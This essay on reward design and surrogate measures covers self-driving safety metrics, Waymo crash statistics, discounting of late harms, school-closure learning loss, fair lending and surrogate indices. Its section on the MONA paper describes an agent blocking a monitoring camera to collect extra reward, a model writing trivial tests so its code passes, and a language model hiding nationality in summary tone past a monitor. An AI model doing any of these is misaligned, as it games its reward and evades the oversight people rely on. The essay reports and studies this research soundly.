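Post-encroachment time (PET) is the gap between one road user leaving a patch of road and another reaching it. If a pedestrian leaves the patch at 12.0 seconds and a car reaches it at 13.2 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds. A camera can measure this without anyone guessing what would have happened next. Songchitruksa and Tarko tried it in 2006 at junctions with traffic lights in Indiana, and found a promising but imprecise relationship with the junctions' crash records. A driver can improve the figure by approaching a crossing so fast that intimidated pedestrians stay on the kerb, which leaves no short gaps to record. A pedestrian who jumps back out of the way doesn't produce a PET either.

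Hard braking is easier to measure, since a phone can detect it. It is usually reported as the number of times per thousand miles that a car decelerates at more than a threshold such as 0.3 g. In the 100-Car Study, drivers with many crashes and near-crashes braked hard more often than the safest drivers. Part of this relationship is circular, because the researchers used hard braking to find near-crashes in the recordings.

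A car can reduce hard braking by anticipating danger, which makes it safer, or by failing to brake when it should. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to make the car behave less erratically, and relied on the person behind the wheel to step in. A company trying to improve its braking statistics could make the same choice, and its figures would look better until a car failed to brake for a pedestrian. Uber's decision doesn't show that it had this aim.

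### Miles per disengagement

California has long required companies that test self-driving cars with a person at the wheel to report their *disengagements*. These are occasions when the automation fails, or when safety requires the person to take over. Journalists and investors have often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The number of miles driven per human takeover is a weak guide to injuries. Companies test on different roads and use their own judgement about which takeovers to report, so a higher figure may only mean easier driving or a stricter definition of a takeover. A company can raise its figure by moving its tests to wide suburban streets. It can also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. The measure is more useful inside a company that keeps its routes and rules the same, where a sudden rise in takeovers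 can reveal a bad software update. It can't be used once cars run without a person behind the wheel, which is when the public depends most on the software.

### Crash rates in simulators

Simulators can produce crashes that are too rare to wait for on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulated traffic environment used to test the planner from Autoware, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 episodes, the planner crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the average rate for human drivers of 1.86 crashes per million miles.

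The paper presents this as evidence that the simulator can estimate crash rates, but finding many crashes doesn't show that the rate is right. Checking the rate would require comparing it with the same planner's crash rate on real roads. The planner also received perfect information about its surroundings, so the test left out mistakes in perception. A company could lower its simulated crash rate by fitting its software to the habits of the simulated drivers, or by making those drivers more forgiving.

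### A benchmark score used as the reward

Benchmarks combine several surrogate measures into one score. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from recordings of real driving, gives a planner a short scene and scores the path it proposes for the next four seconds. Its PDM score (PDMS) is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area, EP measures progress from 0 to 1, TTC is 1 if time to collision stays acceptable, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100. The benchmark's designers found that PDMS matched results from interactive simulation better than older measures of how closely a path copied a human driver's. Because this finding is about simulated driving, it doesn't show that PDMS predicts injuries.

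PDMS passes the preference test that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards, because a car that stays still without breaking any rule scores 7/12 (0.58) and one that causes a serious collision scores 0. But its indifference point is still very lenient, at a 42% chance of a collision. Below that, trying for a perfect score of 1 has a higher expected score than staying still.

In *CARE-Drive*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this score as a training reward. Their model first learns to drive by imitation. Two more networks then learn to correct its path, one adjusting the car's position and the other its heading. During reinforcement learning, these networks generate eight candidate corrections for each scene and learn to favour those with higher PDMS. In the last stage of position training, a plan that meets all the safety and comfort requirements also earns a progress bonus of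 EP × (2 − EP).

The bonus lets riskier plans outscore staying still, even though only compliant plans can earn it. A perfect plan now scores 2 and staying still scores 0.58 as before, so the break-even chance of collision rises from 42% to 71%. As with other driving rewards, this matters only when the car has no safer way to make progress.

The corrections raised the model's PDMS from 86.5 to 88.8 on 12,146 test scenes, but in a random sample of scenes, collision compliance improved in 50 and got worse in 33. Ma and colleagues also compared their model, CARE-Drive, with AutoVLA, an earlier driving model. CARE-Drive scored 0.8 points higher overall, mainly because it stayed on the road more and made more progress, but it did worse on collisions (98.4 against 99.0) and on time to collision (95.3 against 96.9). The 95% interval for the overall difference ran from −0.1 to 1.7, so the two models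 may be equally good by this measure.

Ma and colleagues then tried heavier penalties for collisions and leaving the road, but neither of the two versions they trained had a lower average safety cost. When they added the penalty to the training for heading, the number of scenes with collision faults fell from 204 to 201, but the number in which the car left the drivable area rose from 497 to 522. These differences are small and come from single training runs, so penalties may still be useful, but the results show that penalising a danger more heavily doesn't guarantee less of it.

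Ma and colleagues also judged the model by PDMS, so its higher score may not mean better driving. The other vehicles in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the car stops abruptly in front of a lorry, the lorry doesn't react, and the score doesn't penalise collisions that aren't the planner's fault.

### What the robotaxi crash figures show

Injury crashes are common enough to count, and Waymo's results are good. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 that covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo summarises it as showing 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the human benchmark, 82% fewer involving cyclists, and 96% fewer at junctions. On its safety page, Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

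| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the numbers of crashes, treat the human benchmark as exact, and cover only chance variation. The serious-injury figure depends on about 3 Waymo crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports and leaves it as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. With so few cases, one or two missing reports could matter, although even six crashes would be about 90% below the benchmark.

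The human benchmark involves more judgement. Waymo uses police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

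The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on current roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data weaken that objection. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

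The IIHS study provides a more independent check, though it's a preprint and uses Waymo's own mileage. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They judged that 22% met this standard, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The uncertainty interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, which accounts only for chance. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

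The San Francisco results show how much the choice of outcome and benchmark can matter. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including suburbs that are probably safer than the dense streets where the robotaxis operated. Waymo weights its benchmark to try to correct for this, which produces a human injury-crash rate in San Francisco nearly three times the one for Los Angeles. In Austin, the IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

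A company could make its record look even better by reporting only crashes in which its car struck another. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. To its credit, Waymo includes crashes in its own figures regardless of fault. About half of its remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Sudden stops by the robotaxis might cause some of these, but we can't tell how many from the totals.

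Together, these studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. They don't support the same conclusion about other companies. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the others don't publish enough mileage data.

### Events that a crash count leaves out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. An engineering firm hired by Cruise concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led the car to pull over when it should have stayed still.

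A crash count would record the Cruise crash as one pedestrian injury. Waymo's method, for example, classifies a crash by the worst injury anyone suffers in the whole sequence. This is standard in traffic research, but if the first impact had already caused a serious injury, dragging the pedestrian would not change the classification. The count also depends on honest reporting. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash.

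A crash record omits dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision, such as Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Austin's school district then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled its software in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Waymo said none of the incidents had caused a collision.

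Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, so 19 cases can't show that Waymo is worse. A fair comparison would divide each kind of driver's illegal passes by the number of stopped buses they met. Still, a car that repeatedly makes this mistake will probably hit a child eventually, so counting illegal passes can warn regulators of a danger that doesn't yet appear in a crash count.

Robotaxis can also hurt people they never touch. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work, for example by blocking a fire engine or entering an emergency scene. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the patient's injury won't appear in the car's crash record. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed. It does this to keep its comparison with police data fair,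 because those data leave out such vehicles too. But both sides of the comparison then miss the same kind of harm, which is a scope error in Pan and colleagues' terms.

These cases show that a company could train or select its software to reduce recorded crashes and receive no signal from some of the behaviour that regulators care about most. Nobody has shown that a reward function caused any of them, and the side-impact mistake, for instance, looks like a failure of perception.

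### Whether a lower average is enough

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a lower average crash rate isn't enough for a car to count as safe. According to Infobae, he warns that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations, playing down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. He and the legal scholar William Widen set out much of the underlying argument in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023).

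Average safety can improve while some people become less safe. For example, a fleet might prevent many crashes caused by drunk drivers, which would mostly benefit people in cars, but hit more pedestrians. Waymo's figures suggest that this hasn't happened to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists as groups, since injury crashes fell by at least 82% for each. The figures don't include separate results for children or wheelchair users, so a problem confined to either group could go unnoticed.

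Koopman also holds that drivers owe other people reasonable care at all times. A human driver who injures a child while illegally passing a school bus is still to blame, even after 20 years without a crash. He and Widen would apply the same standard to machines, asking in each case whether an attentive, sober person would have avoided the harm. The standard is a convincing way to decide who should pay for an injury, but a less convincing way to decide which cars to allow on the road, because a car could fail it in a few cases and still injure far fewer people than the drivers it replaces.

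A further premise is that regulators should treat a repeated dangerous behaviour as a defect even in a product that saves lives overall. American vehicle recalls already work this way. A carmaker must repair faulty brakes even if its cars have excellent airbags, and NHTSA continued the school-bus investigation despite Waymo's injury statistics.

A company has to decide whether to release a car before the car has driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed to learn its death rate. A claim that the average death rate will be lower is therefore a prediction, and the evidence for it has to come from engineering, testing and surrogate measures. Waymo seems to accept this. It says that its crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough", and that it makes that judgement before release using a separate safety case.

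The main reply is that average harm matters most, because an injury is just as bad for the victim whether a drunk driver or a software fault causes it. Waymo estimates that its cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on consistent data from millions of miles instead of overreacting to one viral video. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than people would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But their argument requires knowing that the cars are slightly safer, which Kalra's earlier work with Paddock shows is hard to establish for deaths.

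Koopman's critics and supporters often don't have to choose between reducing average harm and removing a defect. Waymo, for example, can fix how its cars respond to school buses while they keep carrying passengers. The two goals conflict when a regulator considers taking the whole fleet off the road. Waymo has recently driven about 17 million miles a month, and its figures imply that average human drivers would have about 50 more injury crashes over the same distance. As an estimate of what a month's suspension would cause, that is probably too high, because robotaxis drive many miles empty and nobody would need to replace those miles. A per-mile rate also can't show whether robotaxis add traffic. But if the true number is anywhere near 50, a regulator would need good evidence of a serious danger to justify a long suspension. The case for suspending Cruise was much stronger, because the company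 had concealed part of what its car did and its record could no longer be trusted.

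## Harms that arrive after the signal

A crash happens while the car is driving, so a reward function can penalise it immediately. Some harms take longer to appear. Traffic builds up over years as travel gets cheaper, and a child who misses months of school may do worse in a test the following year. A late harm can have little or no effect on what an agent learns because discounting shrinks the penalty, because the episode ends first, or because so many actions contribute to the harm that the agent can't tell which ones to avoid.

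### How a late harm drops out of the return

Discounting applies at every step, so a harm at a given delay counts for less when the car acts more often. With a discount factor of 0.99, a harm one minute away keeps 55% of its weight if the car acts once a second, but only 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, if it acts ten times a second. An engineer who speeds up the controller without changing the discount factor therefore makes the car give far less weight to later harms, perhaps without noticing. Raising the factor to about 0.999 would preserve the original weights.

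Public policy needs discount factors much closer to 1. For a harm to keep a share w of its weight after n steps, the discount factor must be w^(1/n). Five years is about 1,826 daily steps, so keeping half the weight over that time requires a factor of 0.5^(1/1826), or about 0.9996.

| Time between decisions | Discount factor | Delay before the harm | Weight it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.99 | 1 minute | 55% |
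| 0.1 seconds | 0.99 | 1 minute | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 0.99 | 1 year | 2.6% |
| 1 day | 0.99 | 5 years | 0.000001% |
| 1 day | 0.999 | 5 years | 16% |
| 1 day | 0.9996 | 5 years | 48% |

Even half weight after five years implies a discount of about 13% a year, which is high by the standards of government economists. The UK Treasury has long used 3.5% a year to appraise public projects, or a daily discount factor of about 0.9999. Designers of learning agents have a practical reason to choose a lower factor. With a factor that close to 1, the return includes rewards from thousands of later steps, most of them unrelated to the action the agent is evaluating, and this noise slows learning.

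Harms that occur after an episode ends have no effect on the return, whatever the discount factor. Suppose a taxi stops in a cycle lane and its episode ends when the passenger gets out. If a cyclist swerves into traffic ten seconds later to get round the taxi, the return stays the same. The designer can lengthen the episode or add an estimate of later outcomes to the final reward, but the second option requires a way to produce that estimate.

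A harm can also fall inside the episode, at full weight, and still teach the agent very little. Suppose that closing schools for 100 days lowers a district's average test score by 0.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), so each day lowers it by 0.001. Suppose also that district averages vary by 0.1 standard deviations for unrelated reasons. For an effect of size δ and unrelated variation of size σ, the expected difference between two groups reaches the usual 95% threshold when each group contains about

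n = 2 × (1.96 × σ/δ)².

Eight closed districts and eight open ones would be enough to detect the effect of the whole closure, but detecting the effect of one extra day would take about 77,000 districts in each group, several times as many as the United States has. Evaluators therefore have to compare whole programmes of action instead of individual decisions, and raising the discount factor doesn't remove that need.

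### Traffic that no trip records

Driverless taxis add mileage between trips, when they wait for requests and travel to pick people up. A reward calculated over each passenger's journey leaves this driving out. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) analysed the mileage Waymo must report to the California Public Utilities Commission, using figures from August 2023 to December 2025. The company's cars drove 86.3 million miles over about 13.8 million trips, with a passenger on board for 53.6% of those miles. The monthly share rose from 36% in August 2023 but stayed between 55% and 57% from mid-2025.

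If a robotaxi has a passenger for 56% of its miles, it drives 1.79 miles for every mile it carries someone. How much of that is extra traffic depends on how the passenger would have travelled otherwise. For each mile of the trip, someone who would have driven the same route adds 0.79 miles, and someone who would have walked adds all 1.79. Someone who would have taken an Uber adds much less than either, because empty driving has been estimated at more than 40% of ordinary ride-hailing mileage too.

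Miles driven without passengers weaken the safety case for robotaxis but don't overturn it. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than its human benchmark. The reduction per passenger mile would be about 68% if the whole fleet drove the same share of its miles empty as it does in California, and if every passenger would otherwise have driven the same route.

Emissions are more sensitive. The robotaxi emits less per passenger mile than the car it replaces only if its emissions per mile are below 56% of that car's. An electric vehicle on a clean grid can meet this threshold when it replaces a petrol car, but it can't emit less than walking or taking a spare seat on a bus that was running anyway. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) warns that *rebound effects*, the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper or easier, could offset or outweigh the direct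 savings from automated vehicles.

Estimates of the total growth in traffic vary widely. Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*, reports on a meta-analysis by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, which found an average increase of 5.95% in vehicle miles, with about 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for unshared ones. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) cites projections of up to 60% more vehicle miles from autonomous services. It also cites a long-run rebound of about 32% in road transport, meaning extra travel cancels roughly a third of the efficiency savings. The 32% figure doesn't come from automated vehicles, and the paper notes that no AI-specific rebound estimates exist yet for the sectors it covers.

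All the reasons for missing a late harm apply to this growth. Empty driving happens between passenger episodes. New demand comes from the price and convenience of the whole service, so no single trip causes it. Naz also suggests that easier travel could encourage people to live farther from work, which would take years, and almost any discount factor used for driving would reduce the weight of that effect to almost nothing. But even with a perfect reward, a driving policy that only steers and brakes could do little about any of this. The people or software that set fares, fleet size and waiting areas have more influence, so their objective needs to include the extra traffic.

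The choice of public statistics matters for the same reason. Our World in Data (2025) charts passenger-miles in Californian robotaxis, counting 15 for three people who share a five-mile ride and none for an empty car. This is a sensible measure of how far people travel, but if a city paid operators by passenger-miles, they could fill the streets with waiting cars to attract a few more riders.

### School closures and the test a year later

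Most countries closed their schools in the spring of 2020. Governments judged the closures partly by infections and deaths, which they could follow from week to week, while evidence about learning took much longer to arrive. Some of that evidence was never collected, because the disruption led the US government to let states skip their annual tests that spring and England to cancel its summer exams.

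Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) later pooled 42 studies from 15 countries in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They estimated that pupils had fallen behind by 0.14 standard deviations, or about 35% of a normal school year's learning. The losses were larger among poorer children. In 2025, the Education Recovery Scorecard, a project led by American university researchers, estimated that the average American pupil was still almost half a grade behind the pre-pandemic level in maths and reading.

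These figures measure the whole disruption, including illness, bereavement, absent teachers and stress, so they can't show the effect of the closures alone. Jack, Halloran and colleagues (2023), in *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores*, tried to isolate that effect by comparing school districts within the same states and local labour markets. Across 11 US states, the share of pupils passing maths tests fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points between 2019 and 2021. The fall was about 13 points smaller in districts that taught fully in person in 2020–21 than in those that taught remotely.

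International comparisons are less clear. Average maths scores in the OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds fell by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022, roughly three-quarters of a year of learning. The OECD saw no clear difference between countries with short closures, such as Sweden and Iceland, and some with long ones, such as Ireland. But *COVID-19, School Closures, and Student Learning Outcomes* (Jakubowski, Gajderowicz and Patrinos, 2024) used the same tests and found larger losses where closures lasted longer.

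The evidence from Sweden, which kept its primary schools open, is mixed. Hallin and colleagues found no loss in young pupils' reading there in 2022, which suggests that open schools protected learning. But Swedish 15-year-olds' maths scores in PISA fell by about 20 points, more than the OECD average.

The comparison between American districts deserves more weight than a ranking of countries, because neighbouring districts have more in common than countries do. It suggests that long periods of remote teaching caused a substantial part of the loss. But almost every American district closed in the spring of 2020, so the comparison can't measure the harm from closing in those first weeks, when the case for it was strongest.

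### A lending rule that harms its intended beneficiaries

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which the causes of harm are known, unlike the case of school closures, where researchers have to argue about what caused the damage. In the model, a bank lends to two groups, one of which has lower credit scores on average. A borrower with a given score repays with probability ρ. Repayment earns the bank a profit and raises the borrower's score, while a default loses the bank money and lowers the borrower's score.

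In the simulation, repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and default takes away 150. The expected change is therefore

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150,

which is positive when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank expects a profit only when that chance is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit thus refuses some people who would probably benefit from a loan, but it doesn't lend to anyone whose score it should expect to fall.

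Suppose a regulator requires *demographic parity*, under which the bank must lend to the same share of each group. The rule looks successful on its first day because approval rates match. The bank can comply by lending less to the better-off group, more to the disadvantaged one, or both, and it picks the cheapest combination. In the simulation, black borrowers were the disadvantaged group and made up 18% of the population. Turning away profitable white borrowers would have cost the bank a lot, so it complied largely by lending to black applicants with lower scores. A borrower with a 50% chance of repaying loses 37.5 points on average.

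Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that receives loans. This *outcome curve* rises until the bank reaches people with a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls, eventually below zero. Demographic parity pushed lending to the black group past that point when a default cost the bank four times the profit from a repaid loan. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that parity did no such harm.

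*Equal opportunity*, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, didn't lower the group's average score in either simulation. But Liu and colleagues prove that under other conditions it can lead to too much lending, or to less lending than the bank would choose for profit alone.

The score distributions and repayment rates came from a real sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, but the changes in score and the bank's costs were assumptions. The result proves that a rule can look fair at first and harm people later, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The model covers one round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless. It also assumes that the bank reads scores correctly. If the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, it lends too little to begin with, and fairness rules are less likely to do damage.

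Judging a lending rule on the day of the decision leaves out whether borrowers later repay or default. Liu and colleagues suggest instead maximising the expected gain in the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that keeps the probability of a rule with unfair long-term effects below a level the user chooses. Both approaches need information about how decisions affect people later, which a government introducing a new programme may not have for years.

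### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a way to shorten the wait for late outcomes. Near misses can stand in for crashes, and a *surrogate index* extends this idea by combining several early outcomes into a prediction of a late one. In their example, they could estimate a Californian job-training programme's effect on average employment over nine years using employment records from the first year and a half.

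The method starts with older data that contain both the early outcomes and the late one. Researchers use these data to build a prediction μ(S, X), where S stands for the early outcomes and X for facts about people before the programme, such as age. They then apply it to a new experiment in which only the early outcomes are available:

estimated late effect = average of μ(S, X) with the programme − average of μ(S, X) without it.

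Suppose a city tests Saturday tutoring. In its old records, each extra point on a school test is associated with £200 more in yearly earnings at age 30, and each extra day of attendance with £50 more. If tutoring adds two points and four days, an index built from these figures predicts a gain of £600 a year, decades before anyone can check the prediction.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this calculation. The first is that nothing hidden influences both who receives the programme and people's outcomes, which random assignment ensures. The second is that the relationship between early and late outcomes is the same in the old data and the new experiment. The third, *surrogacy*, is that once the early outcomes and background facts are known, knowing who received the programme does not help predict the late outcome. In practice, this means the programme may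 affect the late outcome only through the early ones.

If the Saturday lessons also put some pupils off university, and this costs the group an average of £900 a year, the true effect is a loss of £300. The tests and attendance records don't show the damage, so the index still predicts a gain of £600. An index for school closures based only on infections and hospital admissions would fail in the same way, because it would count the benefit of closing but not the lost learning. Adding attendance and short reading tests to that index would make the assumption more plausible.

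Surrogacy can fail even when every effect passes through the early outcomes. Ambitious parents, for example, may get their children to school more often and also help them find good jobs. If the old records don't include parental ambition, the index counts the effect of the parents' help as an effect of attendance. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how hidden causes like this can make an index overestimate the late effect. In the worst case, a change improves the early outcome and damages the late one, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A change to a website, for instance, might increase visits this month but lose more customers over the year.

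Companies have tested surrogate indices more thoroughly than governments have, because they run many experiments and wait only months for the results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with effects measured at 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. High overall agreement is easier to reach if most experiments have no clear effect.

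*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows why it can help to predict a long-term outcome instead of using an early result directly. After the first month, its index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting based on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Many companies nevertheless use something close to the early result alone. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), people in industry also use the term "surrogate index" for a short-run effect on one metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor.

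These tests cover weeks and months of customer behaviour, so they are limited evidence that an index can predict a child's earnings in 20 years. Goodhart's law also applies to an index. If a school system rewards teachers for raising it, they may drill pupils for the test, and each test point may then predict less about later earnings.

### The case against longer horizons

Forecasts of late outcomes are uncertain, and people with a stake in the result can skew them. They can change the estimate substantially just by choosing a different discount rate. A permanent loss of £1 million a year is valued at £50 million today at a rate of 2%, and about £14 million at 7%.

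The dispute over robotaxi traffic shows how much a forecast can depend on its assumptions. In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs (2026) examined the 25 studies in Naz and Mattingly's meta-analysis and found that simulations dominate this research. He objects that the models inflate predicted mileage by assuming automation will make travel cheaper and less of a burden, and that few use the observed behaviour of robotaxi passengers. He points out that the share of Waymo's mileage driven empty has fallen from about 63% to about 44% since 2023.

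The available figures can make robotaxis look either good or bad for traffic. Riggs is right that the forecasts need better data, but his own figure, a falling share of empty miles, is also selective. It starts when the service was new and inefficient, and Abdelhalim shows that the decline has nearly stopped since mid-2025. It also doesn't measure whether people travel more than they used to.

The objection also has a technical version, because an agent that plans with an inaccurate model can make larger errors the further ahead it looks. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2016) showed that such an agent can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one its designers care about.

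Still, leaving a late harm out gives it a weight of zero, which is often the least plausible estimate. In 2020, few people could have believed that months without school would do children no harm. Governments can also make the estimates harder to manipulate by counting what they can measure, such as the miles cars drive empty, and checking whether any plausible value for the rest would change their decision. Because late harms are uncertain, an optimiser should not rely heavily on one long-run figure, but it should still take those harms into account.

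The other objection is that a long horizon gives an agent more opportunity to cheat. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired, high-return strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In one test environment, an agent on a grid has to push a box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for both. The second box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so cheating is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that considers only the next few steps has no reason to block the camera.

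Their remedy, called MONA, separates how far ahead the overseer looks from how far ahead the agent optimises. In place of the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning counts, MONA uses the overseer's approval, so the agent maximises

immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the action helps in future.

The overseer gives this approval without seeing the consequences. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways whose benefits the overseer can recognise beforehand.

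Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program, and earned reward when the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to better programs, though the measured reward was lower.

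In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never detected this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to its performance.

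An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if its overseer fails to appreciate it. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that stores the expected test answers. In January 2025, its designers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. Their experiments were small and built to make cheating possible, so they are better evidence about how the cheating works than about how often it would occur in traffic control or public policy.

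The grid experiments also tested intermediate horizons, in which the agent counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and ignores all later ones, whereas discounting never reduces a later reward exactly to zero. Longer horizons generally improved performance but made the camera trick more common. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave strong performance without cheating. A rough forecast of a late harm may therefore be good enough to guide an agent that optimises over a short period.

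For an epidemic planner, this would mean scoring each week's restrictions by their immediate results plus a forecast of how much learning children will lose. Experts would make that forecast before the results came in. A surrogate index would probably be more accurate, because it uses the attendance and test scores that follow. But when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the simulated results of an action in the loan task, the hidden signals about nationality came back. A planner rewarded using a surrogate index could similarly learn to raise attendance figures and test scores without protecting children's learning.

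## Choosing what a public policy should maximise

Before an epidemic planner can weigh lost schooling against infections, someone must decide to include schooling in its reward and how much a lost month matters. Researchers who build simulated planners make these decisions themselves, often stating them in a line or two of a paper. Their reward functions are a useful guide to what a government would have to decide.

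### A town with ten hospital beds

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) introduced PandemicSimulator, which Pan and colleagues later used for their epidemic experiments. The simulator models a town of 1,000 people hour by hour. Each person has an age, a household and a routine that takes them to school, work, shops or a hair salon, where they may catch the virus from someone they meet. An infected person goes through a latent period and an infectious one, and then recovers or becomes critically ill and may die. The hospital has room for ten critical patients.

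The simulated government sees test results and hospital numbers, but not the true number of infections. Once a day, it can move up or down one stage on a five-stage scale.

| Stage | Main rules | Cost per day in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | Sick people stay at home, better hygiene, gatherings of at most 50 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | Masks, 30% fewer contacts, gatherings of at most 25, schools and hair salons closed | 0.035 |
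| 3 | 50% fewer contacts, no gatherings | 0.065 |
| 4 | 70% fewer contacts, offices and non-food shops also closed | 0.1 |

With n people in critical condition and a hospital capacity of C, the reward for a day is

r = −0.4 × max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |change in stage|.

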